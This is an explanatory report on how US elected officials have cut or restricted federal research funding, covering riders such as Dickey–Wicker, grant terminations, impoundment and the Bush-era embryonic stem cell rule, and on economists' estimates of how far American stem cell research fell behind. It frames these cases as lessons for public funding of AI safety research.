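# When Research Funding Changes with Elections: Stem Cells, Gun Violence, Climate Science and the Lessons for AI Safety

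## How can a government withdraw money from a field of research?

Universities carry out much of the basic research in the United States, and the federal government pays for a large part of it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, makes over 60,000 grants a year in support of more than 300,000 researchers, according to *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Elected officials decide how much money there is and, within limits, what it may pay for, while panels of scientists usually judge which projects deserve it. Occasionally politics intervenes, and a whole field loses, or nearly loses, its funding because of what it studies. The best-known American cases are human embryonic stem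 cells, gun violence and climate.

These cases are relevant to researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because some of their public support comes through the same channels: the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. A new government could redirect that support by any of the methods officials have already used on the older fields, where the harm and the responses are documented.

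### The path of a federal research dollar

No money leaves the US Treasury without an appropriation, a law in which Congress gives an agency money for a fiscal year. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. Saturno and Lynch (2022) explain in *The Appropriations Process* that the executive branch may not overspend an appropriation, spend it on something else or, except in limited circumstances, refuse to spend it.

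The annual cycle begins with the president's budget request, a proposal that has no force until Congress appropriates money. By law it is due on the first Monday in February, though the FY2027 request came out in April 2026. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber then study the request, usually hold hearings, and write one bill each. One bill covers the health agencies, including the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and another covers the NSF and NASA, whose satellites supply much of the data on climate. Both chambers must agree on a text, and the president must sign it. If they miss the 1 October deadline, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that continues funding, usually at about the previous year's level. FY2027 began under a stopgap that runs to 11 December 2026. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the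 Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

Appropriations laws typically give a lump sum to an account and leave the details to report language, the instructions and clarifications that congressional committees publish alongside the law. For example, the statute funds the CDC's birth defects account, and the accompanying text divides the sum among programmes (Sekar 2024, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview*). Report language does not bind an agency as a statute does, but agencies are under strong pressure to follow it (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*), and Congress sometimes writes parts of it into the law by reference. Otherwise, a research programme named only in a committee report depends on the agency's willingness to follow the report.

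Next the agency holds a competition. At the NIH, the law requires two levels of peer review: a panel of scientists, often called a study section, examines each application, and then the advisory council of the relevant institute does so. Both kinds of meeting need advance notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. When the agency makes an award it "obligates" the money, which means that it enters a legal commitment to pay. The NSF also awards grants by competition, and it matters most to the social sciences, mathematics and computer science, as Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* describes. (The Congressional Research Service, or CRS, is Congress's own research office.)

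The grant usually goes to the university, and it arrives in instalments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines a "budget period" as the time in which a recipient may spend one funded portion of an award. It normally lasts a year. A laboratory that wins a five-year NIH grant in FY2027 therefore tends to have money for only the first year. It can expect funding for the other four, but that depends on appropriations Congress has not yet made.

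### Six places where politics can stop it

At each stage of this path, somebody can interrupt the flow of money. The methods differ in who can use them, how fast they take effect, and how much work a successor would have to do to restore the funding.

| Method | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What a successor must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget request | President | Next fiscal year, if Congress agrees | Send a higher request the next year |
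| Rider | Congress, normally with the president's signature | When the next appropriations law takes effect | Win enough votes to leave it out of a later law |
| Executive decision on what is eligible | President or agency head | Days | Issue a new order; if the decision is a regulation, repeat the rulemaking |
| Grant termination | Agency | Days | Reinstate the award, if the project's staff are still there |
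| Dismissal of the staff who run grants | Agency head | Weeks to months | Recruit and train replacements |
| Impoundment | President or agency | At once | Release the money before the appropriation expires |

A low budget request is the weakest of these methods, since Congress can ignore it. The FY2026 request included about $181.4 billion for research and development, 6% below the estimated FY2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Congress largely rejected or softened the proposed cuts to education and research, as Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) recounts. The president then asked for steep cuts again, proposing for FY2027 to reduce the NSF by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University. The House Appropriations Committee, which his own party controls, has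 proposed to hold NASA at $24.4 billion against his request of $18.8 billion, the American Institute of Physics reported. A president can easily repeat a request, and agencies can see from it which programmes the White House would like to shrink.

A rider is a condition attached to an appropriations law, and it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. The word can also mean a provision unrelated to the appropriation that carries it, according to the GAO glossary reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Appropriation Rider*. House rules generally keep new policy out of spending bills but allow limits on the use of the money, which is why so many riders provide that "none of the funds" may go to a certain purpose, a form described in the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*. Senate rules also restrict riders, but only while a bill is moving through the chamber.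 Streeter (2007) points out that an enacted rider has the force of law even if a member could have blocked it earlier. The most important example here is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which forbids the CDC to use injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control".

A rider can outlast an executive order, even though a rider expires unless Congress renews it and an order has no expiry date. Congress has renewed the Dickey Amendment for three decades, whereas the stem cell rule that President George W. Bush announced in 2001 ended when Barack Obama replaced it by order in 2009. A president can revoke an order with one signature, but removing a rider takes a majority willing to fight over one sentence in a bill that funds whole departments.

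A decision is that easy to reverse only while it remains an order. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and 41 other agencies proposed new government-wide regulations on grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which "senior appointees" would check applications before any award, and discretionary awards would, where applicable, have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The argument for such a check is that voters elect the president but not the review panels. Critics fear that it would let each administration fund the science it prefers. A final regulation would stay in force under the next president until a new rulemaking or an act of Congress displaced it.

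Congress can use a rider to protect research from the executive as well as to restrict it. It responded to the OMB rule with a rider in the stopgap law of September 2026, which bars OMB from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). More than 100 organisations have since complained to Congress that other agencies are copying the rule anyway. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) lists the NSF among those that have proposed similar rules and NASA among those that have tried to adopt parts of it. Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee after her party won the November elections, wants any final FY2027 agreement to block the OMB rule.

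Grant termination means ending a research award before its agreed term is over. Current federal regulations (eCFR) let an agency do this, to the extent the law permits, when an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and require agencies to state every termination provision in the terms of the award. The NIH terminated over 1,800 grants between February and June 2025, after presidential orders against spending on "equity" and "gender ideology". The OMB proposal would widen the clause to cover any termination an agency considers to be in its interest.

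Recipients can go to court, but which court depends on the claim. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, grantees who allege viewpoint discrimination may currently sue in an ordinary district court, while those with a contractual complaint must use the Court of Federal Claims. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court left standing an injunction that protects one class of grantees there. An appeals court in another region had lifted an injunction against the same presidential orders. Nearly two years after the orders were issued in January 2025, researchers still could not be sure of the law.

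A field can lose money without any grant being terminated. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's glossary of grant terms gives the federal definition of termination and adds that "a lack of available funds is not a termination". If a smaller appropriation leaves nothing for a laboratory's third instalment, the laboratory loses two or three years of work and has no termination to contest.

Agencies can also keep the grant budget but dismiss the people who run the grants. Without staff to organise review panels, sign awards and release instalments, the money is not paid out. Legal protection against this is patchy. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, an overview of the law with a list of rulings, records no violation in staff cuts at three oversight offices of the Department of Homeland Security, but a violation at the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a grant-making agency whose functions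 the administration had reduced. The rulings may differ because the law protects money rather than jobs. A later administration can reopen the posts quickly, but it will find it harder to replace people who know a field and its researchers.

Impoundment occurs when the executive branch withholds or delays spending money that Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows it in two forms, and the president must notify Congress of either. A deferral postpones spending for a narrow set of reasons and may not extend past the fiscal year. For a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel the money and may hold it for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency must make the money available again.

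Some delays in spending are lawful. In 2017 the Department of Energy held up new awards at its advanced energy research agency for several months to check them against the new administration's priorities. GAO found no violation because the department worked quickly and released nearly all the money. In 2025 GAO did find a violation at the NIH, which had terminated grants and, for almost six weeks, stopped publishing the notices required for review meetings. The health department replied that the NIH had since caught up on its reviews. Impoundment is powerful because most appropriations last one year, and a later administration cannot release money that has already expired.

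### The three fields

Officials did not use the same method on each field, and the parties did not always line up neatly.

| Field | Main method | Years | Party alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic stem cells | Executive decision on eligibility, alongside a rider on embryo research | 2001 to 2009 (the rider dates from 1996) | A Republican president set the limit and a Democrat lifted it; some Republicans in Congress voted to loosen it |
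| Gun violence | Rider, with a cut to the CDC's budget | Since 1996 | A Republican Congress wrote the rider and a Democratic president signed it; Congresses under both parties have renewed it |
| Climate science | Low budget requests; since 2025 also grant terminations and staff dismissals | Under several administrations, most sharply 2017 to 2021 and since 2025 | Republican presidents proposed the deepest cuts; Congress, including Republican majorities, refused many of them |

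A human embryonic stem cell (hESC) comes from an embryo a few days old and can become any cell type in the body. Scientists grow the cells into a cell line, a population from one source that laboratories can share, and the usual way of starting a line destroys the embryo. People disagreed about the embryo's moral status, which no experiment could settle. The Catholic Church, many evangelical Protestants and other opponents of abortion hold that an embryo is already a human life, so no medical benefit can justify destroying it and taxpayers should not have to pay for it. Supporters of the research, including patients' groups and some prominent conservatives, hoped for treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. They answered that the embryos were left over from fertility treatment and that clinics would discard them anyway.

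In the early 1990s the CDC funded studies that treated shootings as a public health problem, much as earlier researchers had treated road deaths. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights organisation, and its allies in Congress objected that officials had already decided that guns were the problem and were using public money to campaign against a constitutional right. They cited public remarks by CDC staff as proof. The researchers replied that counting injuries and looking for their causes is not advocacy, whatever a legislature later does with the findings.

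Climate research draws opposition mainly because of the policies it might support. If emissions from fossil fuels are warming the planet, governments have a reason to restrict coal, oil and gas, which would cost companies, workers and consumers money. Critics, most of them Republicans or allied with the energy industry, argue that projections are too uncertain to justify these costs, that agencies have favoured alarming results, or that NASA should explore space and leave the study of Earth to other agencies. Most climate scientists and most Democrats reply that the human cause of warming is well established and that the country needs the measurements whatever policy it chooses. They add that nobody can go back and fill a gap in a temperature record.

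## What did the 2001 embryonic stem cell rule forbid, and how often did the policy change?

The rule that President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 barred federal funding for research on any human embryonic stem cell line created after that day. It did not make any research illegal or restrict private, state or local funding. The rule was one of six changes in the federal position between January 1999 and September 2010. Throughout that time, Congress renewed the same funding rider every year in almost the same words, while lawyers, presidents and judges disagreed about what the rider covered and what else the government should refuse to fund.

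### One embryo, many experiments

About five days after fertilisation, an embryo is a hollow ball of cells. It contains a clump of about 30 cells, called the inner cell mass, from which the body would grow. To start a stem cell line, a scientist removes these cells, which destroys the embryo, and puts them in a dish. The cells keep dividing without specialising, so the scientist needs no more embryos to maintain the line.

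So the embryo is destroyed once, in one laboratory, and many other laboratories may then work with the cells for decades. Most of the legal dispute was about whether those later experiments count as part of the destruction.

Congress first passed the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, a budget rider, in 1996, before scientists had isolated human embryonic stem cells. It is named after Jay Dickey, the Arkansas Republican whose name is also on the gun rider, and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. It bars federal health money for creating embryos for research and for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed, discarded", or knowingly exposed to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), the appeals judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that Congress seems to have passed it chiefly to stop President Bill Clinton from acting on an NIH report that favoured funding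 research on embryos from fertility treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013) adds that the amendment halted the NIH's work on guidelines for embryo research in general.

In November 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported the first stable human embryonic stem cell lines in *Science*. Because of the rider, Thomson had done this work with private money, some of it from Geron, a California biotechnology company. Wisconsin then offered the cells to other scientists, who might ask the NIH for grants to study them, so the NIH had to find out whether it could legally fund that research.

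### The 1999 opinion and the plan of August 2000

Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded in a memorandum of 15 January 1999 that the rider protects embryos and that stem cells are not embryos. The NIH could therefore pay for research on cells that somebody else had already derived, but not for deriving them.

On 25 August 2000, the NIH published guidelines based on this opinion. They would have allowed grants for work on lines derived, without federal money, from frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment. They set no cut-off date, so new lines could also have qualified. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* reported at the time that some members of Congress thought the plan unlawful because, in their view, the rider already barred funding for research that depended on destroying an embryo, no matter who destroyed it.

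Clinton left office before the NIH had funded any projects under the plan. Early in 2001 Bush told the agency not to fund any, and in April the health department postponed the meeting that was to review the first applications.

### What Bush allowed and what he barred

Bush announced in a televised address that federal money could support research on stem cell lines that already existed, where the embryos had "already been destroyed". The embryos had to be surplus from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent without being paid. In November 2001 the NIH withdrew the parts of the 2000 guidelines that dealt with cells from embryos.

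| Activity | Federal money, 2001 to 2009 | Private, state or local money |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a line that existed by 9 August 2001 | Allowed, if the line met the consent conditions | Allowed |
| Research on a line created later | Barred by Bush's rule | Allowed |
| Deriving a new line | Barred by the Dickey–Wicker Amendment | Allowed, unless state law forbade it |
| Creating an embryo for research | Barred by the Dickey–Wicker Amendment | Allowed, unless state law forbade it |

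The second row shows what Bush added to existing law. Under Rabb's opinion, the government would not pay anyone to destroy an embryo, but a laboratory that destroyed one with private money could expect federally funded customers for the cells. Bush's cut-off date meant that no new line would have such customers, so federal grants could not encourage anyone to make one.

Bush spoke of about 60 existing lines, and the NIH's registry eventually listed 78 eligible ones, but only about 21 ever became available to researchers. Many of the others were at an early stage when the NIH counted them and never grew into usable lines, and some owners did not distribute theirs. The usable lines had also been in contact with mouse cells, which scientists used at the time to keep stem cells alive. This contact made the lines less attractive for treating patients.

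The rule also affected work that it did not forbid. Suppose a biologist had an NIH grant to study one of the Wisconsin lines and a foundation grant to study a line created in 2004. If the NIH grant had paid for her incubator, her microscope or her technician's hours, she could not use them for the 2004 line. The NIH let institutions do both kinds of work in one room if they kept the costs separate. But a mistake could cause trouble with federal auditors, so many universities preferred to buy a second set of equipment or open a separate laboratory, and private donors paid for duplicates of things the laboratory already owned.

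Studies disagree about how much this slowed the field. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, found that American work lagged at first and then largely recovered. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total amount of American work.

### Was it a gift or a restriction?

Bush's supporters presented the rule as new money for science, and they had a point. Johnson and Williams (2005) reported in *Stem Cell Research* that he had announced federal funds would support research on these cells "for the first time". Even the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body and an opponent of limits on funding, says in a statement that federal funding began under Bush. His supporters also considered the rule a fair moral compromise,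 because patients might benefit from cells that already existed, and taxpayers who objected would not have to pay for, or encourage, the destruction of more embryos.

Scientists and patients' groups instead compared the rule with the August 2000 plan, and by that measure it was a restriction. The NIH had finished the guidelines and was about to review applications when the new administration stopped the process.

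Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters more depends on the year. In August 2001 nearly all existing stem cell lines predated the cutoff, so the two policies would have funded much the same experiments. Each good line made later widened the gap between them. By 2006 federally funded researchers were confined to a small set of old lines while their colleagues abroad used newer ones.

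Some opponents of embryo research who shared Bush's premise were also dissatisfied with the compromise, because they thought it wrong to benefit from the destruction of embryos at all. Supporters of the research objected that the cut-off date saved none of the embryos that would be discarded anyway. This objection is strong only against someone who wanted the rule to reduce the number of embryos destroyed. A defender of the rule could accept it and still hold that the government should not take part in destroying them.

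Congress twice voted to remove the cutoff date. Bush vetoed the first bill in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Democrats won control of Congress that November, and in January 2007 the House introduced and passed a similar bill within six days, according to Johnson and Williams (2008), in *Stem Cell Research*. It had 211 cosponsors. Bush vetoed the Senate's version in June and the same day ordered the government to support ways of obtaining similar cells without destroying embryos. Neither bill would have changed the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, and even the strongest supporters of the research in Congress were not trying to make the government pay for deriving the cells.

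### Obama's order and the lawsuit

President Barack Obama revoked the rule on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. His order let the NIH fund stem cell research "to the extent permitted by law", so the rider still applied. The agency received about 49,000 comments on its draft guidelines and published the final version on 7 July.

The new guidelines replaced the date with ethical conditions. A line qualified if it came from an embryo that a couple had created to have a child and no longer needed, and if the donors had consented in writing and received no payment. The NIH refused to fund research on lines from embryos made for research, saying that the public had reached no consensus about them. It also declined to admit Bush's lines automatically, though many commenters asked it to. Under the guidelines, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* of the later lawsuit, lines from earlier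 donations had to go through a review of how the donors had consented, unless they already met the new standard. The NIH approved the first lines on 2 December 2009, almost nine months after Obama signed the order ending the old policy.

Opponents then sued the health department in August 2009. The plaintiffs included James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked only with adult stem cells. The trial court dismissed the case because it thought none of the plaintiffs had suffered an injury that would entitle them to sue. In June 2010 the appeals court ruled that the two scientists could sue, because more money for embryonic stem cells meant more competition for the grants they applied for.

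On 23 August 2010, in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, forbidding the NIH to fund any hESC research. According to Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet?* (2012), he did so without further argument or warning. He reasoned that these cells can't be studied unless someone has destroyed an embryo, so the destruction is part of the research. This argument applied to the cell lines funded under Bush as much as to those funded under Obama, so if it was right, the NIH had been breaking the law since 2001.

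The government told the appeals court that the injunction would close eight projects worth $9.5 million, on which 45 NIH scientists worked, Courthouse News reported. The government's estimate did not include grants to universities. The appeals court suspended the injunction in September, so the NIH had stopped processing new grants for only a few weeks. It resumed without knowing whether it would win the case.

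It did win, in a 2–1 decision on 29 April 2011. The judges used a two-step test from a 1984 case, *Chevron*. If a statute is clear, the court applies it. If it is ambiguous, the court accepts the responsible agency's reading as long as it is reasonable. At the first step, the majority noted that the rider concerns research in which embryos "are" destroyed, and the present tense suggests that it does not cover embryos destroyed before the project began. The plaintiffs replied that "research" can mean the whole process, including derivation. Ginsburg, writing for the majority, answered that this showed at best that the text was ambiguous. At the second step, he found the NIH's reading reasonable, since the agency still refused to fund any project that would destroy an embryo. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and accused her colleagues of "verbal jujitsu", according to Stanford Law School's *Stem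 Cell Injunction Reversed!* (2011).

Lamberth then ruled for the government on 27 July 2011. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld that ruling in *Sherley, et al. v. Sebelius, et al* (August 2012), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

The government's victory now looks less secure. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. The Court added that earlier decisions based on the old test still stand, which makes the *Sherley* ruling harder to challenge. A new challenger could still argue that the *Sherley* court found the NIH's reading reasonable without deciding whether it was the best one. However, a health department that wanted to adopt the plaintiffs' reading could no longer count on the courts to defer to it either.

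### Reprogrammed cells and the pause of 2026

While Congress was fighting over the date, scientists found another source of similar cells that didn't require destroying an embryo. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells, which returned them to a state much like that of embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Biologists call these induced pluripotent stem cells, "pluripotent" meaning able to become nearly any type of cell.

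Reprogramming eased the dispute because opponents of embryo research could now support stem cell research without reservation, and a scientist studying, say, the neurons of a patient with Parkinson's disease could start from the patient's own skin cells. Most researchers in the field think embryonic cells are still needed, because reprogramming can leave traces of the cell's original type and scientists need embryonic cells for comparison.

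Federal funding of hESC research continued through Donald Trump's first term, from 2017 to 2021, although his administration restricted work on human fetal tissue, which comes from abortions. In his second term, some Republicans in Congress wrote to him asking him to end the hESC funding. On 22 January 2026, the NIH stopped funding any research with fetal tissue from elective abortions. It had supported 77 such projects in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

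The next day, NIH (2026) paused the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public whether newer methods could replace hESCs. Scientists may still use the 503 lines already on its registry, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. The agency justified the pause by citing a lack of demand. It had added no line since December 2023, its spending on hESC research had been roughly flat since 2019, and its support for reprogrammed cells was growing. In the accompanying announcement, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, spoke of moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete".

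The existence of reprogrammed cells thus became a reason to withdraw support from embryonic ones. The NIH's figures do not settle whether that is justified, because neither flat spending nor a fall in new lines shows that scientists could do without the lines they have. Spending may be flat because the field has what it needs, and new lines may have fallen because 503 are enough for most purposes.

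The Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group opposed to abortion, argued for ending the funding in its *Public Comment* (2026), while a federation of American biology societies asked the agency to resume approvals (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). The ISSCR called the cells irreplaceable and found no justification for the pause. It also argued that limiting the research would not save a single embryo, according to *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026). Scientists had made the same objection to Bush.

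Like Bush's rule, the pause closes the list to new lines on a given day and leaves the existing lines open. It is much milder in practice, because the list has more than twenty times as many lines as researchers could actually obtain under Bush. The comment period closed on 24 April 2026, and in September the NIH's policy office still described the review as under way. Obama's order remains in force, so the NIH director could restart approvals with another notice. The administration could also take the larger step of ending the funding altogether, without asking Congress to change the rider.

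## Did American embryonic stem cell research fall behind?

Most people who have studied the question agree that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell behind in 2001 and recovered much of the lost ground from 2004, but they disagree about the size of the loss. One group of economists estimates that American work in 2002 and 2003 was less than half of what it would otherwise have been. Another group found no significant effect over the decade, and two Korean researchers found that the damage was concentrated in the making of new cell lines.

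Researchers disagree partly because nobody can observe what American laboratories would have done if Bush had not limited federal money to stem cell lines that already existed. Each group has to estimate this from a comparison, and its answer depends heavily on which comparison it chooses.

### The alarm of 2006

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, reviewed the 132 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by the end of 2004. Americans wrote a third of the 2002 papers but only a quarter of the 2004 papers. They blamed the funding policy, and newspapers reported that the United States was falling behind.

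The New Atlantis, a journal that supported Bush's rule, pointed out in its reply, *Stem Cell Spin* (2006), that "a third" in 2002 meant three papers out of ten, and "a quarter" in 2004 meant 20 out of 77. American output had therefore grown almost sevenfold in two years. The United States published 46% of all the papers, far more than any other country, and trailed only the rest of the world combined. More than 85% of the papers described work on lines that Bush's rule allowed, even though many of the scientists worked abroad, where the rule did not apply.

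The reply was right about the small numbers. With ten papers in a year, one more or one fewer moves the American share by about ten percentage points. But the growth in American output doesn't rule out falling behind, because foreign output grew faster. The 46% figure is also hard to reconcile with the yearly counts in the same article. Americans wrote 23 of the 87 papers from 2002 and 2004, so a 46% share overall would require them to have written 38 of the other 45.

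The New Atlantis defended the rule on moral grounds rather than on research output, and admitted that the rule might slow some useful research in America or prevent it from happening there at all.

To judge the effect of the rule, one needs to know what share of stem cell papers the United States would normally have produced. Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, compared countries' output of stem cell papers with their output in other areas of biomedicine, and found that the countries doing better than expected generally had permissive policies. Levine also noted that the first two studies of the United States, one of them his own, had both compared stem cell papers with a control group of publications and found the country lagging. The economists extended this approach.

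### Difference-in-differences, with invented numbers

A restriction can hold back American research even if American output rises. Suppose that American laboratories published 100 stem cell papers a year before a restriction and 120 a year after it, while foreign laboratories, which the restriction did not affect, went from 100 to 200. If the Americans would otherwise have kept pace, they would also have published 200 papers a year, so their actual output was 40% lower than it would have been.

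This is a simple difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not. Anything that helped or hurt both groups equally, such as a better way of growing the cells, cancels out.

A trend that affects only Americans does not drop out, however. In these years other countries were spending more on science, so the American share was shrinking in many fields that nobody had restricted. One can allow for this by repeating the comparison in a second field:

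| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, American papers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Stem cells, foreign papers | 100 | 200 | 2.0 times |
| Unrestricted field, American papers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Unrestricted field, foreign papers | 100 | 200 | 2.0 times |

In the unrestricted field, American output grew by a factor of 1.5 and foreign output by a factor of 2.0, a ratio of 0.75. In stem cells, the factors were 1.2 and 2.0, a ratio of 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.75 gives 0.8, so the restriction reduced American stem cell output by 20%, half the 40% shortfall suggested by comparing stem cell growth alone.

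The 20% figure is correct only if, without the restriction, American stem cell work would have slipped by the same proportion as American work in the other field. Nobody can test this directly, so the usual check is whether the two fields moved together before the restriction began.

### Sixteen founding papers

Furman and colleagues used citations to make this double comparison. They started with a report the NIH published in June 2001, two months before Bush's speech, which listed the most important articles on stem cells. Sixteen of these were about human embryonic stem cells and appeared in the citation database. The economists collected the papers that cited them up to 2007 and assigned each one to the country of its reprint author, the person readers write to for copies. They reasoned that anybody who works on these cells has to cite at least one of the articles that first described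 them, so the citations show where later research was done.

The comparison field was RNA interference, a way of switching off a chosen gene with double-stranded RNA. It was also an American breakthrough of 1998, and biologists in 2001 thought it about as important as embryonic stem cells. No president restricted it. The two fields' methods were also so different that laboratories could not easily move between them. If many laboratories had left stem cells for RNA interference, the restrictions would have affected the comparison field too.

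In 2001, American follow-on work on embryonic stem cells was 51% below the level the comparison predicted. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. Because these gaps are measured against a prediction, American output could have grown even while it fell short.

The economists also estimated the shortfall for each year. It was largest in 2003, at 60%, and was 21% in 2007. They call the 2007 result statistically indistinguishable from foreign output, but this doesn't show that the Americans had caught up. The margin of error runs from roughly 48% below the predicted level to 20% above it. Full recovery is therefore possible, but a 21% shortfall is still the best single estimate.

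The paper's abstract gives a different figure, a lag of 35–40%, and the economists don't show how they calculated it. The closest result in the paper itself is the average shortfall for 2002 to 2007, 41%, so the abstract's figure is best read as an average over years that varied widely. It is much too low for 2003 and too high for 2005, when the shortfall was 26%.

The check on earlier years found American work already about 36% below the predicted level in 1999, well before the rule, though this estimate is barely statistically significant. By 2000 the shortfall had fallen to 11%. These early estimates rest on few citations and vary widely, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single year, but they do not show that the decline began before Bush.

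Furman and colleagues also tried two other comparisons. One used articles printed next to the founding papers in the same journals. The other used 93 founding papers on adult or animal stem cells, for which Bush's rule had not changed the funding.

| Comparison field | Shortfall in 2001 | Shortfall in 2002–2003 | Shortfall in 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring articles in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
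| Other stem cell research | 28%, could be chance | 36% | None |

The early loss appears in every row, but its size varies, and the later loss disappears in the last row. The economists distrust that row because a laboratory can fairly easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult cells. Such switching is a good reason for caution but doesn't obviously explain the result. If American scientists had moved into other stem cell work, they would have raised American output there and made the loss in embryonic work look larger than it was. The comparison would hide a loss only if Bush's rule had also discouraged Americans from working on other stem cells. That is possible, since the American share of citations to papers on those cells began to decline in 2003.

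### Who lost most

The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 highest-ranked American universities and 46% at other American institutions. Output at the top universities dropped in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. At the other institutions, it dropped in 2001 and had not fully recovered by 2007. After interviewing scientists, Furman and colleagues concluded that the rule hurt most where laboratories depended most on federal money. Rich universities could find private donors, as Harvard did, but took several years to raise the money and set up separate laboratories.

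International partnerships also protected some research. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States declined the most. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no loss afterwards. A partner in Israel or Britain could use public money to work on new lines, and the American could contribute work that complied with the rule at home.

Some of this may reflect only a change in how papers were classified. If a scientist in Ohio who would have published alone instead found a co-author in Israel, the all-American group lost a paper and the mixed group gained one, but the research still went ahead. We can't tell from the separate results for each group how often this happened. In their main estimate, the economists counted every paper with at least one American address as American and still found a large early loss, so partnerships did not make up for all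 of it.

### The rule or the uncertainty

Furman and colleagues estimate that a project in this field takes six months to a year from start to publication, so the rule Bush announced in August 2001 can have affected few of that year's papers. Yet American work was already 51% short that year.

Furman and colleagues treat 2001 as a separate shock. Scientists had been preparing for federal grants under the Clinton administration's guidelines when a close election brought in a president who might forbid the funding. The economists say this uncertainty, rather than the president's eventual rule, may have discouraged research in the early 2000s.

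If they are right, the rule might even have helped, because it clarified which lines scientists could use and provided the first federal grants for work on them. But the shortfall grew in 2002 and 2003, which looks more like harm from the rule. It could also be a late effect of the uncertainty, since a biologist who decided in early 2001 not to learn to grow these cells would not have published on them in 2003. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the same scientists faced the uncertainty and then the rule within a few months.

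### Counting every paper

Vakili and colleagues asked whether the United States had a smaller share of embryonic stem cell papers than of papers in comparable fields. They searched Scopus, a large database of journal articles, and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They credited each paper to every country in which one of its authors worked. The United States was credited with 34% of them, compared with 34% for RNA interference and 31% for other stem cell research. The last figure covers papers since 1980, and it falls to 29% when limited to the years in which embryonic stem cell research existed.

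By this measure the Americans did as well in the restricted field as in the unrestricted ones, or slightly better. The researchers found an early lag until about 2005, when state governments began to pay for the research, but concluded that the rule had no significant effect on the total.

They also classed ten other countries, including Germany, Japan and France, as "constrained", typically because the law forbade the research. These countries produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells. Thirty-four countries with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, produced 54% of the embryonic papers and 43% of the others. So countries that restricted the research itself had a much smaller share of embryonic work than of other stem cell work, while the United States, which restricted only federal money, kept its usual share. The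 policies may not explain the whole difference, since a country that bans such research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it.

### The loss in making new lines

Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, divided 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. Most were about differentiation, the process by which stem cells turn into nerve, heart or other specialised cells. The American share of these papers rose steadily over the period, from 25% to 33%. Only 94 papers were about deriving or maintaining stem cell lines. The American share of these was 25% up to 2001, fell to 14% from 2002 to 2005, and recovered to 27% from 2006 to 2008.

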